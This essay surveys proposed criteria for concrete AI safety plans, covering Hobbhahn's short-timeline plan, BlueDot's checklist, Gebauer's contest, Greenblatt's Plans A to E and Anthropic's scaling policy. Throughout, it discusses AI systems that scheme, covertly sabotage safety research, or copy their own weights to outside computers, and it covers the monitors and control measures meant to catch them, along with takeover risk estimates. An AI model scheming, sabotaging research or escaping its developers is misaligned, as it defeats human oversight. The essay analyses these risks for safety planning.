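# What makes an AI safety plan concrete: the criteria proposed in 2025 and how AI developers' documents met them

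## The complaint that no AI developer had published a plan for short timelines

An AI safety plan describes how a company that builds advanced AI intends to keep its systems from causing serious harm. A full plan specifies who does what, when and with what resources, and what evidence would make the company change course. In *What's the short timeline plan?* (January 2025), Marius Hobbhahn complained that detailed public plans of this kind were missing, although several AI companies expected AI as capable as their own best researchers within a few years. Hobbhahn works at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, but he wrote in his own name and called the post low-effort. Other critics took up the question, and between them they asked for stated assumptions, named owners, committed resources, dated milestones and rules for changing course.

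The complaint concerns short timelines, the view that AI able to replace a top AI researcher could arrive within about two to four years of the time of writing. Such AI could come to do most of the research that produces the next AI systems, which is called automated AI research and development (R&D). The pace of human researchers would then no longer limit progress, and people would have less time to notice and correct a fault in any one system. Hobbhahn's post focuses on one such fault, scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend while appearing to comply.

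The complaint depends on the differences between three kinds of document that developers can publish about such dangers. A safety framework is a policy that ties safeguards to capability thresholds, meaning levels of dangerous ability. RAND (2024), an American policy research organisation, describes these frameworks as matching a model's capabilities and risks to safety requirements that the company commits to meet, and gives as examples Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, both first published in 2023. A research agenda lists the technical problems a developer wants to solve and the methods it will try. A safety plan assigns the work. To prevent the theft of a model's weights, the learned numbers that hold its abilities, a developer might promise in a framework to strengthen security once a model can automate research, or propose in a research agenda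 to study tamper-resistant hardware. In a plan, it would name the team that installs the hardware, give that team a budget and a deadline, and decide beforehand what happens to the next training run if the team misses the deadline.

### The question and the forecast behind it

Hobbhahn imagined an AI company that fully believes it will build AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) by 2027. The company will carry out whatever plan he gives it, but will accept a delay of at most three months. Such a company is unusually willing, but three months is too short for any plan that begins with stopping until the science has matured. He wanted the real companies to publish their own plans, leaving out secrets, so that governments, academics and civil society could criticise and improve them. He also suggested a prize for the best plan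 from anyone else.

He took the 2027 date from his own median forecast, which ran year by year to the end of the decade. In the table, "elicitation" means testers' efforts to draw out a model's full ability.

| Year | Forecast |
|---|---|
| 2024 | AI does machine-learning engineering tasks that take people about 30 minutes fairly reliably, and tasks of two to four hours with strong elicitation |
| 2025 | AI does tasks of two to four hours reliably and, with strong elicitation, sometimes produces medium-quality research, such as a paper for a conference workshop |
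| 2026 | AI does eight-hour tasks reliably and, with strong elicitation, sometimes produces novel research that a top conference would accept |
| 2027 | An AI can replace a top researcher at an AI company with no loss of capability |
| 2028 | AI companies have between 10,000 and 1 million automated researchers; AI can automate approximately every knowledge-based job |
| 2029 | Robotics has become much better; AI can fully automate more than 95% of the economically valuable tasks of 2024 |
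| 2030 | Billions of AI systems with superhuman general abilities work in every part of society, including politics and the military |

Hobbhahn gave several reasons for taking short timelines seriously. Since OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, AI had progressed faster than most people expected. AI companies predicted similar timelines, and although they have an incentive to exaggerate, former employees such as Daniel Kokotajlo and Miles Brundage still predicted short timelines after leaving, when that incentive was weaker. Hobbhahn also saw no remaining fundamental obstacle. He had once thought there was about a 30% chance that models would fail to make good use of extra computing time while answering, but OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 persuaded him that this was unlikely to be a barrier. Tamay Besiroglu had argued that a hardware shortage could limit how fast AI systems could improve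 themselves. Hobbhahn thought this was possible, but he also found it plausible that they could keep improving themselves through software alone.

Readers can accept the complaint even if they think the table's dates are probably years too early. Hobbhahn asked those with longer timelines only to grant his dates a probability above 10%, which he thought was enough, given the stakes, to warrant a plan.

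The early rows of the table held up fairly well on the best-known benchmark. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is the time a human needs for software tasks that the model completes half the time. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), lists METR's estimates as 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), three hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours for the last. But Hobbhahn had written "reliably", and success half the time is a generous reading of that word. The Decoder, in *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, reported that Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%.

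Real work also looks harder for AI models than the benchmark tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Ramez Naam used figures that OpenAI and Google released about tasks inside their own companies to estimate the length of task that AI models complete with 80% success. He got about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after an adjustment in the models' favour, and 9 minutes for Google. He calculated that the benchmark trend would have predicted lengths 33 and 41 times greater, or roughly nine and six hours. Hobbhahn's figure of eight hours for 2026 was therefore close to the trend but far above Naam's estimates. Part of the gap arises because METR bases task lengths on how long programmers with general skills take, and a specialist may need as little as a tenth of that time.

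There is less evidence for the research half of the forecast. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* described a test in which six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model that volunteers had already optimised heavily. The two best, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, sped it up by about 1% and 1.5%, and the project's maintainer found many of the ideas usable but unoriginal. The test was narrow, and stronger models have come out since.

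In November 2026 it was still unclear whether the forecast for 2027 would prove right. That month METR published the results of an 11-week investigation into Anthropic's internal research. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found the company's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, mostly because of AI, and that human researchers still controlled the process. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised the same findings by saying that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own. Outsiders can hardly check either statement, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, as METR's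 *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

### Two minimum conditions

Hobbhahn named two things that developers must achieve, at a minimum, to keep the default outcome from being catastrophic. One is to protect a model's weights at level SL4 or higher on RAND's security scale by the time an AI can replace a top researcher. Otherwise, a thief could run the model without the developer's safeguards, or the model could copy itself to outside computers. Most other safety work would then lose much of its value, since nobody could guarantee that whoever held the weights was applying it.

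RAND grades security by the attackers a system can likely stop. SL1 is enough against amateurs, SL2 against most opportunistic professionals, and SL3 against criminal syndicates and disloyal employees. An SL4 system can likely stop most standard operations by the leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies, which the top nations can mount more than 100 times a year. SL4 requires four independent layers of security, hardware protection where software alone can't be trusted, and larger sacrifices of convenience and productivity than the lower levels. SL5 is for the few operations that the most capable states make their top priority, and RAND judged in 2024 that no one could yet achieve it.

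A commenter under Hobbhahn's post concluded that a company at SL4 should expect to lose its weights if a leading state makes stealing them a top priority. That seems right on RAND's definitions, and the weights of a model that can do AI research are a plausible top priority. Hobbhahn had written that developers probably could not implement all of SL5 within two or three years and would have to choose among its measures. He added that some of those measures take years to develop, so a company that waits until it needs them will not have them in time.

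Even SL4 was probably some way off. No company states its level publicly, but the speaker in *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, guessed that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps beginning on SL4. Hobbhahn's condition also covered algorithmic secrets, the know-how that would let a rival build a comparable model without stealing the weights. These secrets may be harder to guard than weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), which adapts the security levels to such knowledge, points out that it sits in code, documents and people's heads, and that a brief conversation can pass some of it on.

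The other condition is that the first AI to greatly speed up alignment research, for example by a factor of ten, does not scheme successfully. (Alignment research is the attempt to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend.) A developer could meet this condition by building a system that has no hidden aims, by catching a system that schemes, or by restricting such a system so tightly that its schemes fail. The last approach is called control. Its leading proponent, the research group Redwood Research, assumes that the model is scheming and then looks for ways to get useful work out of it safely.

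Hobbhahn singled out this system because his approach depends on it. He pictured one or a few AGI projects, almost certainly in the United States and protected by its government and military, that keep their best model from the public and use it largely for safety research. That model might do a century of human work in less than a year, and developers would use its results to make the next, stronger model safe. If the first model were secretly working against its developers, they would be using sabotaged research to build its successor. His post is mostly about how to reach that first model safely and covers the period after it only briefly.

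### What he assumed would not change

For a timeline of two or three years, Hobbhahn thought it prudent to assume little help from science or politics. Developers would have better versions of their existing tools, but no major breakthrough in interpretability (reading a model's internal workings), scalable oversight (supervising systems whose work people cannot easily check) or the alignment of superhuman systems. Governments might turn some voluntary commitments into law or require outside audits, but they would conclude no major treaty and pass no large statute in the United States or Britain. A commenter noted that this assumption leaves the work mostly to the companies. Hobbhahn also assumed that nobody would be willing to stop racing, and that AGI would come from the existing type of model with much more training, during which its written reasoning might stop being readable or honest.

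He also listed some less cautious assumptions without discussing them, including trustworthy leaders who would actually turn their first AGI to safety research, no war, and sufficiently good international governance. The governance assumption fits poorly with a forecast of no major treaty. He described the list as things he would like to be true. A developer writing a real plan would have to decide which of them it could count on.

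### Why the existing frameworks seemed too coarse

Hobbhahn credited the safety frameworks with improving the companies' preparedness and letting outsiders see and criticise the broad outline of their thinking, but he objected that they lacked detail. He wrote that every section of his own sketch could be a 50-page report. On monitoring, for example, he wanted to know which monitors a company would build, in what order, and how it would measure whether they worked. RAND had noticed a similar gap in 2024, when it wrote that the frameworks made security a key component but that the companies behind them had "not yet defined concrete plans for security measures".

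Hobbhahn did not expect companies to publish their plans in full. He most wanted a company's own decision-makers to know the plan, including how much risk the leadership was accepting and what evidence would make the company pause. His next priority was sharing it with outside experts, under confidentiality agreements if necessary, and his last was sharing it with the public. He thought the public had a moral claim to considerable detail but expected cautious press offices to prevent its release. Even so, he thought companies could publish something much fuller than Anthropic's framework. He also considered Sam Bowman's checklist and Holden Karnofsky's 2022 proposals insufficient for the stakes, though he acknowledged that neither man had meant to write a complete plan.

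### His verdict on his own sketch

Hobbhahn's own sketch of a plan combines known techniques: monitoring what models do and how they reason, restricting them as if they were scheming, studying how scheming arises, testing all of these defences, and strengthening security and the company's safety culture. He compared it to asking whether a car could at least have brakes, and he openly acknowledged its faults.

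The assumptions were not explicit enough. A better plan would state where the risk comes from, how large it is, what risks the developer will accept, and what its safety budget is, meaning the delay, money, computing power and staff it will give up to reduce risk. It would also connect those figures to actions. He proposed an exercise in which someone sets a budget and a level of risk, works out which measures the budget allows, and estimates how much those measures would reduce the risk compared with doing nothing. He thought even rough guesses would be informative.

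He had also combined measures without evidence that they fail independently, and the value of combining them depends heavily on whether they do. Suppose two monitors each miss one harmful action in ten. Together they will miss only one in a hundred if their misses are unrelated, but still one in ten if they miss the same actions. Hobbhahn wanted experiments to test this, for instance on whether monitors that read a model's output fail in the same cases as simple probes of its internal activity.

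Parts of the sketch were also inconsistent. He asked developers to keep a model's reasoning readable even if this made costs up to twice as high in ordinary uses and up to five times as high where the stakes are greatest. A company that refuses to wait more than three months might well refuse to accept those costs too.

Hobbhahn had written that a plan lacking any one of his top-priority measures would very likely end in catastrophe. A commenter objected with the example of a developer that keeps the first research-accelerating model's reasoning readable and honest, and monitors it, but adds no other controls as a second line of defence. The commenter argued that it is hard to believe this one omission makes catastrophe very likely without also believing that the full plan would probably fail. Hobbhahn conceded the point. He replied that he meant omitting such a measure would raise the danger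 above the level he thought humanity should accept, which is well below certain catastrophe. He did not give a number for that level.

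## What critics said a concrete plan must contain

The five criteria for a concrete plan are assumptions, owners, resources, milestones and branches. Hobbhahn and other critics each asked for some of them between 2022 and 2026, but none required all five. An owner is a person or office that is responsible for an action and has the authority to carry it out. A milestone is a checkable result due by a set date or before a model reaches a set level of ability. A branch is a written rule such as "if we observe this, we will do that".

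### The 2022 challenge to Anthropic and DeepMind

The demand for stated assumptions goes back at least to 2022, when OpenAI described its plan for alignment research in a blog post. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI, disagreed with OpenAI's plan to use relatively unaligned AI to help align AI, but they thought it very important that the company had a plan and had made it public. Their colleague Rob Bensinger wrote up a challenge to Anthropic and DeepMind, the other major developers that said they were concerned about existential risk, to do the same. A company's plan could be "a branching one" if the company expected to resolve crucial uncertainties later.

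Bensinger did not expect events to follow anyone's plan, but he argued that writing one forces a company to put its crucial assumptions in one place, where people can notice contradictions. When new information undermines an assumption, the company can trace which policies depended on it and change them. Publishing plans would let other researchers debate them and would make companies compete to have the most sensible one.

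He allowed companies to be vague about some details, such as insights that would help others build more capable AI, or unusual ideas that are hard to explain in a public document. But he wanted much more than a promise to work out how to build AGI and then be especially careful with it. He did not ask them to say who would do the work, what it would cost or when it was due.

The argument for having a plan was stronger than the accusation that the two companies had none. Yudkowsky's impression was that neither company had a plan, not even a secret one, but MIRI had not shown them a draft before publishing. One commenter would have been very surprised if either company had done very little strategic thinking, but less surprised if it had no agreed view or clear written document. If the companies had done the thinking without writing it down, they would still have missed the benefits Bensinger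 described, which come from putting it in writing. Bensinger offered to publicise any replies and edit the post if MIRI had been wrong.

### BlueDot's checklist

BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that runs courses on AI safety, makes the clearest demand for owners and dates. It defines a plan as a set of proposed actions that answers "who does what, when, how and why?" The "why" covers both how an action serves the wider goal and why the people concerned would want to take it. BlueDot avoids the word "strategy" because people often take it to mean a set of goals or a list of desirable characteristics. This distinction may come partly from *Good Strategy Bad Strategy*, a management book in which Richard Rumelt criticises managers who mistake goals for strategy. An early BlueDot draft, *Criteria for an AI safety plan*, has a heading for notes on the book.

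BlueDot groups its criteria under two mnemonics. It treats SAFE as essential and CRISP as nice to have.

| Property | What BlueDot wants from a plan |
|---|---|
| **S**ufficient | If people carry out all the actions, the world ends up in a good state. The plan should cover at least misuse, authoritarianism and loss of control. |
| **A**ction-orientated | It gives people actions they can take. A list of future events is not enough. |
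| **F**easible | People could plausibly carry it out. This generally excludes plans in which someone must act significantly against their own interests. |
| **E**ncompassing | It covers every action needed, in all countries and until the world is safe. |
| **C**lear | Newcomers can quickly understand it, probably because it is public and starts with a short summary. |
| **R**obust | It still works when parts of it fail. |
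| **I**nformed | It rests on evidence, and people can tell early on whether it is working. |
| **S**pecific | It has enough detail for people to judge whether and how to contribute. Some people now working in AI safety should find that it has no role for them. |
| **P**ositive | It offers a future worth wanting as well as a way to avoid catastrophe. |

BlueDot wrote a prompt for grading plans with an AI model. Under the action-orientated heading, the model has to check whether the plan gives its actions "clear owners and timelines" and avoids vague advice such as "increase research". The model also has to consider whether the necessary funding, talent and political capital are plausibly available, what happens if key assumptions prove wrong, and whether anyone would know that the plan needed adjusting.

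Together these questions touch on all five criteria, though some only weakly. For example, money can be plausibly available even if no one has committed it, and a backup option counts as a branch only if someone has written down what evidence would make the company switch to it. BlueDot also listed robustness and specificity as nice-to-haves, much as Bensinger had made branching optional.

BlueDot meant its criteria for the whole AI safety field, so not all of them apply to a single company. No developer could write an encompassing plan in BlueDot's sense, because the plan would have to cover people all over the world, including those who oppose it. The question about owners and timelines is easy to apply, since a company can assign work to its staff and set deadlines.

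The checklist's author was probably Adam Jones, who worked at BlueDot Impact. Commenting on Hobbhahn's post, Jones wrote that he and his colleagues had "thought a bit about criteria for good plans". The criteria seem to be slightly older than Hobbhahn's post. In its working notes, *How to construct a good AI safety plan*, BlueDot scored six ways of developing a plan against the four SAFE properties. It added two more on 13 and 20 December 2024 without scoring them, so it was probably using the criteria before then. BlueDot released the finished checklist later, alongside a post whose author recalls spending more than 100 hours on AI safety strategy "in January", presumably January 2025.

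### Gebauer's contest

Hobbhahn had suggested a prize for the best plan, and in July 2025 Peter Gebauer's *Contest for Better AGI Safety Plans* proposed a contest to award one. Gebauer managed research on technical AI governance at ERA, an organisation in Cambridge, but made the proposal independently. He wanted entrants to take seriously the possibility that AGI would arrive within two to four years, with no major safety breakthrough before then. They could submit a full plan, a module covering one important part, or improvements to an existing plan.

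Gebauer wanted entries to be concrete, ideally with sample timelines, team structures, estimated costs, threat models (accounts of how the harm could come about), justifications for trade-offs, or ways to deal with failures. He also wanted them to be "forecast-aware", assuming short timelines but responding to developments that changed the forecast. One quality he admired in existing work was branching advice, meaning advice to do one thing if another happens.

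This list comes closer to the five criteria than anything else the critics wrote, but Gebauer made none of it compulsory. His draft guidelines told entrants to provide a short summary and at least touch on five subjects:

- how developers overcome the technical difficulties of building safe transformative AI
- how they overcome the social and political difficulties
- which transformative uses come first, and how the world changes
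- how the world handles a possible intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI
- the plan's biggest uncertainties and weak points

An entrant could cover all five without naming a team, a cost or a date.

Gebauer used Manifund, a website where people seek funding for projects, to propose contest budgets of $50,000–75,000, about $100,000 and about $250,000. To show that contests can work, he cited an earlier one on AI alignment whose organisers had paid out $275,000 for ideas and objections, some of which they had missed in hundreds of hours of thought. He planned to take submissions for three months, until late October, and announce the winners about a month later. When he applied, he had raised no money in the previous 12 months. It is unclear whether he later found funding or held the contest.

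Gebauer's proposal was itself fairly concrete. He named himself as organiser, costed the organising work at $48.76 an hour for 15 hours a week, and listed responses to eight things that could go wrong, such as weak submissions or biased judges. Failing to raise the money was not one of them. Nobody had yet committed the resources he had estimated, and a developer's plan can have the same weakness if the leadership has not approved its budget.

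### Which critic asked for what

Hobbhahn mainly contributed the safety budget and the branches to the list. In *What's the short timeline plan?*, he wanted developers to decide in advance what would make them pause, and when they would respond to signs of scheming by doing nothing, retraining the model or discarding it. He came close to asking for owners when he wrote that every AI company should have a full team to build monitors, but he did not make ownership a general criterion for plans.

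Two later writers strengthened the case for stating assumptions. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sorted plans by political will and lead time (how far a developer is ahead of its nearest competitor). Dickens (2026), in *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans*, listed conditions that a developer's plan depended on and wanted companies to say what they would do if a step failed. The table leaves out Greenblatt, who described possible plans but did not set criteria for them.

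| Source | Assumptions | Owners | Resources | Dated milestones | Branches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bensinger, 2022 | Yes | No | No | No | Optional |
| *What’s the short timeline plan?*, January 2025 | Yes, including the size of the risk | Partly: a team for monitors | Yes: a safety budget | Partly: security and scheming goals tied to capabilities | Yes: evidence for a pause, responses to scheming |
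| BlueDot Impact, probably 2025 | Partly: what happens if they prove wrong | Yes | Partly: plausibly available | Yes: timelines for actions | Partly: backups and adjustment |
| Gebauer, July 2025 | Partly: set by the contest; threat models optional | Optional: team structures | Optional: estimated costs | Optional: sample timelines | Optional: responses to failures and new forecasts |
| Dickens, June 2026 | Yes: the conditions behind each step | No | No | No | Yes: what to do if a step fails |

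Every critic in the table addressed assumptions and branches in some form. But only BlueDot clearly asked for owners and timelines, and only Hobbhahn asked a company to say how much it would give up for safety.

A developer could therefore object that none of its critics had set out the full standard they are holding it to. This objection is partly reasonable for documents from early 2025. Google published its technical approach to AGI safety in April, three months before Gebauer listed team structures and costs, and Gebauer called it the most thorough example of an alignment plan. But any large project normally has owners, budgets and deadlines, so an AI company should think of them without outside critics suggesting them.

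### One vague sentence, rewritten

Suppose a developer writes, "We will invest in alignment research as capabilities grow." Nobody could show that the company had broken this promise, because any spending counts as investment, no particular person is responsible, and the work has no deadline. Each of the five criteria removes some of this vagueness. The company and its figures below are invented.

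The company can begin by stating its assumptions: "We expect our models to be able to do most of our research by the end of 2028, and we think we are six months ahead of our nearest competitor. Our main worry is that such a model would secretly sabotage the research we give it." Critics can then dispute the forecast, the lead or the choice of worry. The company has also set itself a deadline for the work.

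The plan also needs an owner: "Our head of alignment will lead the work against sabotage and may stop any internal use of a model." The power to stop a model matters as much as the job title, because without it the head of alignment would take the blame for failures that only someone else could prevent.

The company then commits resources: "She will have 60 researchers and 15% of our research computing power until the end of 2028, and we will accept a delay of up to three months." The maximum delay is half of the assumed lead, so readers can see how much of that lead the company is willing to give up. This is a small version of the budgeting exercise Hobbhahn proposed.

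The milestone needs more care, because a badly chosen target is easy to hit. If the company promised only that its monitors would catch 95% of sabotage, a monitor that flagged everything would pass. The company therefore also limits false alarms and has outsiders set the test: "By 30 June 2027 her team will have monitors that catch at least 95 of every 100 acts of sabotage that outside testers hide in realistic research tasks, while flagging no more than 1% of harmless work."

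The last requirement is to specify what happens if the team misses the target. Developers have written contingency plans that leave this open. A commenter on *Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"* quoted a statement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company "would significantly change our plans" if the balance between the benefits and harms of releasing its models shifted. The commenter took him to mean that OpenAI was ready to stop its continuous releases and reconsider. Altman's statement could also describe a much smaller change, because it doesn't specify how to measure the balance or what the new plans would be.

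With a stricter branch added, the invented company's promise reads:

> We expect our models to be able to do most of our research by the end of 2028, and we think we are six months ahead of our nearest competitor. We worry most that such a model would secretly sabotage the research we give it. Our head of alignment will lead the work against sabotage and may stop any internal use of a model. She will have 60 researchers and 15% of our research computing power until the end of 2028. By 30 June 2027 her team will have monitors that catch at least 95% of the acts of sabotage that outside testers hide in realistic research tasks, while flagging no more than 1% of harmless work. If the monitors miss that target, we will postpone our next major training run until they meet it or three months pass. If they still miss it then, we will start the run, but a person will have to approve every change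 a model makes to its successor.

The last rule is uncomfortable to read because the company announces that it will go ahead even if its main defence has failed the test. The original sentence would have allowed the same thing without anyone noticing.

### Concrete and sufficient are different

The rewritten promise meets all five criteria, so people can tell what the company has promised to do. That makes it concrete but not sufficient to prevent harm, because the company could keep it and still cause a disaster. A model might sabotage research in a way no tester had imagined. A thief might steal the model's weights while the monitors worked perfectly. If the company reached its last rule, tired staff might approve changes they did not understand.

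BlueDot distinguishes a concrete plan from an adequate one. It lists "sufficient" separately from "action-orientated" and "specific", and warns that solving the alignment problem would not be enough by itself. MIRI's staff made the same distinction when they praised OpenAI for publishing a plan they disagreed with.

BlueDot's attempts to write its own plan suggest that the two qualities can also be hard to achieve together. In one attempt, its staff started from individual risks, imagined scenarios for each, broke the scenarios into steps and looked for a way to block every step. BlueDot says about five risks produced about 25 scenarios, 125 steps and potentially thousands of interventions. Many of these were concrete, but they tended to be small fixes, some conflicted with one another, and the method gave little guidance on which mattered most. BlueDot had earlier scored different planning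 methods, making rough guesses before it had tried most of them, and those scores suggested the same difficulty. It expected that working backwards from jobs already considered important would produce a plan high in action and low in sufficiency, while the three methods it rated high for sufficiency got only a medium score for action.

A plan can also be sufficient without being concrete. If every developer stopped building more powerful AI until scientists knew how to control it, much of the danger would go away, but "everyone should stop" assigns no one the job of making that happen. Some writers judge plans mainly by such outcomes. The first criterion in Parikh's *Five plans for navigating the intelligence explosion* is the safe and secure development of powerful AI that is not catastrophically misaligned. Such a criterion helps people choose a goal, but they still need owners and dates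 to reach it.

A plan's concreteness is much easier to check than its sufficiency. A reader can look for an owner or a deadline in the document, but judging sufficiency means predicting how future AI systems, rival companies and governments will behave. Concrete promises also make that judgement possible. A critic of the invented company could argue that three months is too short or that 95% is too low, and suggest a better figure.

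Precise figures can make a weak plan look rigorous, though. A team that must catch 95% of sabotage by June also has a reason to prefer easy tests. Even with outside testers, it may end up tuning its monitors to the kinds of sabotage those testers usually try.

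## Stated assumptions about timelines, risk and lead time

A developer should state its assumptions before its actions, because the assumptions determine which actions fit. A nine-month security upgrade makes sense if dangerous models are two years away, but if they are six months away, the company needs something quicker, such as limits on what its own staff can do with the models it already has. A critic who sees only "security upgrade" can't tell whether the company is careless or expects the danger later. The most important assumptions are when dangerous models will arrive, the size and source of the risk, the safety budget and the lead time.

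### The arrival date

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasting group, released a scenario called *AI 2040*. In it, superintelligence (AI that surpasses people at everything) would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments agree to delay it until 2040. The group calls this delay Plan A and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction.

Each government would have to check what the other was doing in its data centres. Scott Alexander, who wrote small parts of the scenario, estimates in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the monitoring technology would take one to two years to get ready. That is enough time if superintelligence is due in 2030, but possibly not if in 2027.

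People who expect superintelligence much later have little reason to want Plan A. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz tells such readers to oppose it and say so plainly. He quotes the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who found the scenario so implausible that he did not know where to start. Because the scenario states its premise, Mowshowitz and Lee can see that they disagree about it much more than about chips or treaties.

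Richard Ngo, who helped critique the scenario before its release, recommended removing the dates so that readers would focus on the details. Mowshowitz replied that critics would then have complained first about the missing dates. Ngo's worry is reasonable for a story meant to persuade the public, but a company can't leave out dates, because its staff need to know when their work has to be finished.

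A date is of little use unless the company also defines what will arrive. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from February, set the threshold for automated AI R&D at a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. By version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from July, there were two ways to cross the threshold:

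- Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost.
- AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly in large part because AI has automated research or engineering, and seems likely to accelerate further.

"Doubling" here means making two years of normal progress in one. If developers normally triple both their computing power and the efficiency of their algorithms each year, they get a ninefold improvement a year, and at double speed they would get an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9). Anthropic added in July that steady progress would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. The company acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

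These details could soon matter because METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up at Anthropic is already close to double, although the estimate and the policy may have different baselines. People could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the forecast event had happened.

### The size and source of the risk

The protection a company needs depends on the source of the risk. If it mainly fears theft of its models, it should spend heavily on security. If it fears that a model will sabotage research, it needs monitors and restrictions inside the company, because a model that can't be stolen can still sabotage the work it is given. If it worries about customers making biological weapons, it needs filters on its public products, which don't prevent theft or sabotage inside the company.

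How much protection is justified depends on the size of the risk. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo thinks developers are more likely than not to lose control of AI under current race conditions. He expects progress to be too fast, the systems too unfamiliar and their work too complex for people to understand. Suppose a three-month delay would reduce the risk by a tenth. If the risk is 50%, the delay lowers it by five percentage points, which would justify almost any commercial loss. If the risk is 1%, the delay lowers it by only 0.1 percentage points, and a company that also expects its models to cure diseases might reasonably hesitate to wait.

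A company also has to say whether it means the total risk from AI or only the risk it adds, which economists would call the marginal risk. Suppose other developers' models carry a 10% risk of catastrophe and this company's models raise it to 11%. The company could truthfully call its contribution small while taking part in something very dangerous.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy requires the company to publish regular Risk Reports and to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little compared with the danger from other companies' models. If the argument that a model adds little risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the report must be approved by both Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. Anthropic must also explain whether the benefits justify the risks, but it did not set a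 maximum risk it would accept. Outsiders can therefore read the reasoning behind a decision but can't tell what level of risk would have changed it.

### Greenblatt's plans, sorted by political will

In his October 2025 post, Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist at Redwood Research, connects the risk to the time available. He describes five situations, A to E, each with less political will to reduce the danger and less lead time to spend on safety than the one before. The table uses "handoff" for the point at which people let AI systems manage the development of further AI.

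| Plan | Who is willing to act | Lead time | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Many countries, in strong cooperation | About 10 years | Invest heavily in safety and let AI improve slowly under control |
| B | The US government | 1–3 years | Secure a lead for the United States and use it for concentrated safety work |
| C | The leading AI company | 2–9 months | Spend the company's own lead on safety, then make a fast and perhaps shaky handoff |
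| D | A small team inside a company | Not stated | Use limited computing power to get safety research out of the models and prepare a plausibly safe handoff |
| E | Almost nobody | Not stated | Try to increase political will |

According to an AI-generated abstract of the post, Greenblatt estimates the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. The abstract gives no figures for the plans between them and doesn't explain how he reached his estimates, so they are best read as one informed person's judgement. The 68-point gap doesn't measure what ten extra years alone would achieve, because Plan A also assumes cooperative governments and far more spending on safety.

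Greenblatt concluded that people should mainly work on Plans C and D, even though Plan A is the safest. A company's staff and leaders can carry out C or D themselves, but Plan A needs several governments. When *AI 2040* came out, Mowshowitz quoted Greenblatt as saying that Plan A was unlikely but that pushing for something like it seemed worthwhile. These positions are compatible, because a company could lobby for a treaty and still prepare for the more likely case in which it has only a few months.

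For a company's own plan, the classification mainly helps expose mismatches. A developer whose research agenda needs a decade is relying on Plan A. If its leaders also say that they can't slow down unless their competitors do, it is probably in Plan D, and the developer will never carry out most of its agenda.

Alexander explains how the AI Futures Project arrived at the ten-year limit in Plan A. The group estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing AI chips. A government that hid the other 1.5% would need somewhat more than a decade to get dangerously far ahead with them. The agreement might also collapse, as arms control treaties have, and better chips and algorithms would eventually let people train dangerous AI on equipment too small to find. Alexander adds that waiting longer also means living longer with other dangers that AI might reduce, such as nuclear war and pandemics.

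The calculation for hidden chips is crude, but it shows how to justify a lead time. The group starts from a rival's resources and estimates how long the rival would need to catch up. A company could do the same using a competitor's computing power and recent rate of progress.

### When to spend the lead

A supplement to *AI 2040* develops Plan C in more detail. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* credits its ideas to "Ryan and Thomas", presumably Greenblatt and his collaborator Thomas Larsen, who called the supplement a very rough draft. They assume that a responsible company leads by 1 to 12 months and that its leaders will slow down for several months if necessary. They also assume that these leaders lean towards going ahead and will accept a large risk to stay in front.

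By default, the company keeps improving its models until they can automate AI R&D and AI safety research. Then it pauses and spends most of its lead making those models trustworthy. It keeps a little of the lead in reserve so that the AI systems that take over the work won't have to rush.

The pause comes late because stronger models can do more safety research per month. A month of delay while models can do only simple tasks yields much less. But the company has to get through the earlier period without losing control of its models, and the plan involves deliberately accepting some of that danger in exchange for more time later. The plan calls for an earlier pause if the company's controls seem likely to fail before then, or if its lead is unusually long.

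Poor security also affects how much lead time a company can count on. If Chinese developers advance mainly by obtaining leaked American models and methods, an American slowdown also slows them and barely reduces the lead. But thieves who take the newest model can eliminate the lead in a day. A company therefore needs to know how its rivals are keeping up as well as how far behind they are.

The authors think a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome of Plan C, even with this use of the lead, because a lead of a few months is too short. They also expect companies to behave less sensibly in practice.

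### What fits into a safety budget

A company that insists on staying ahead can delay for safety by no more than its lead. If its lead is L months and it is willing to give up a share s of that lead, it can delay by up to s × L months.

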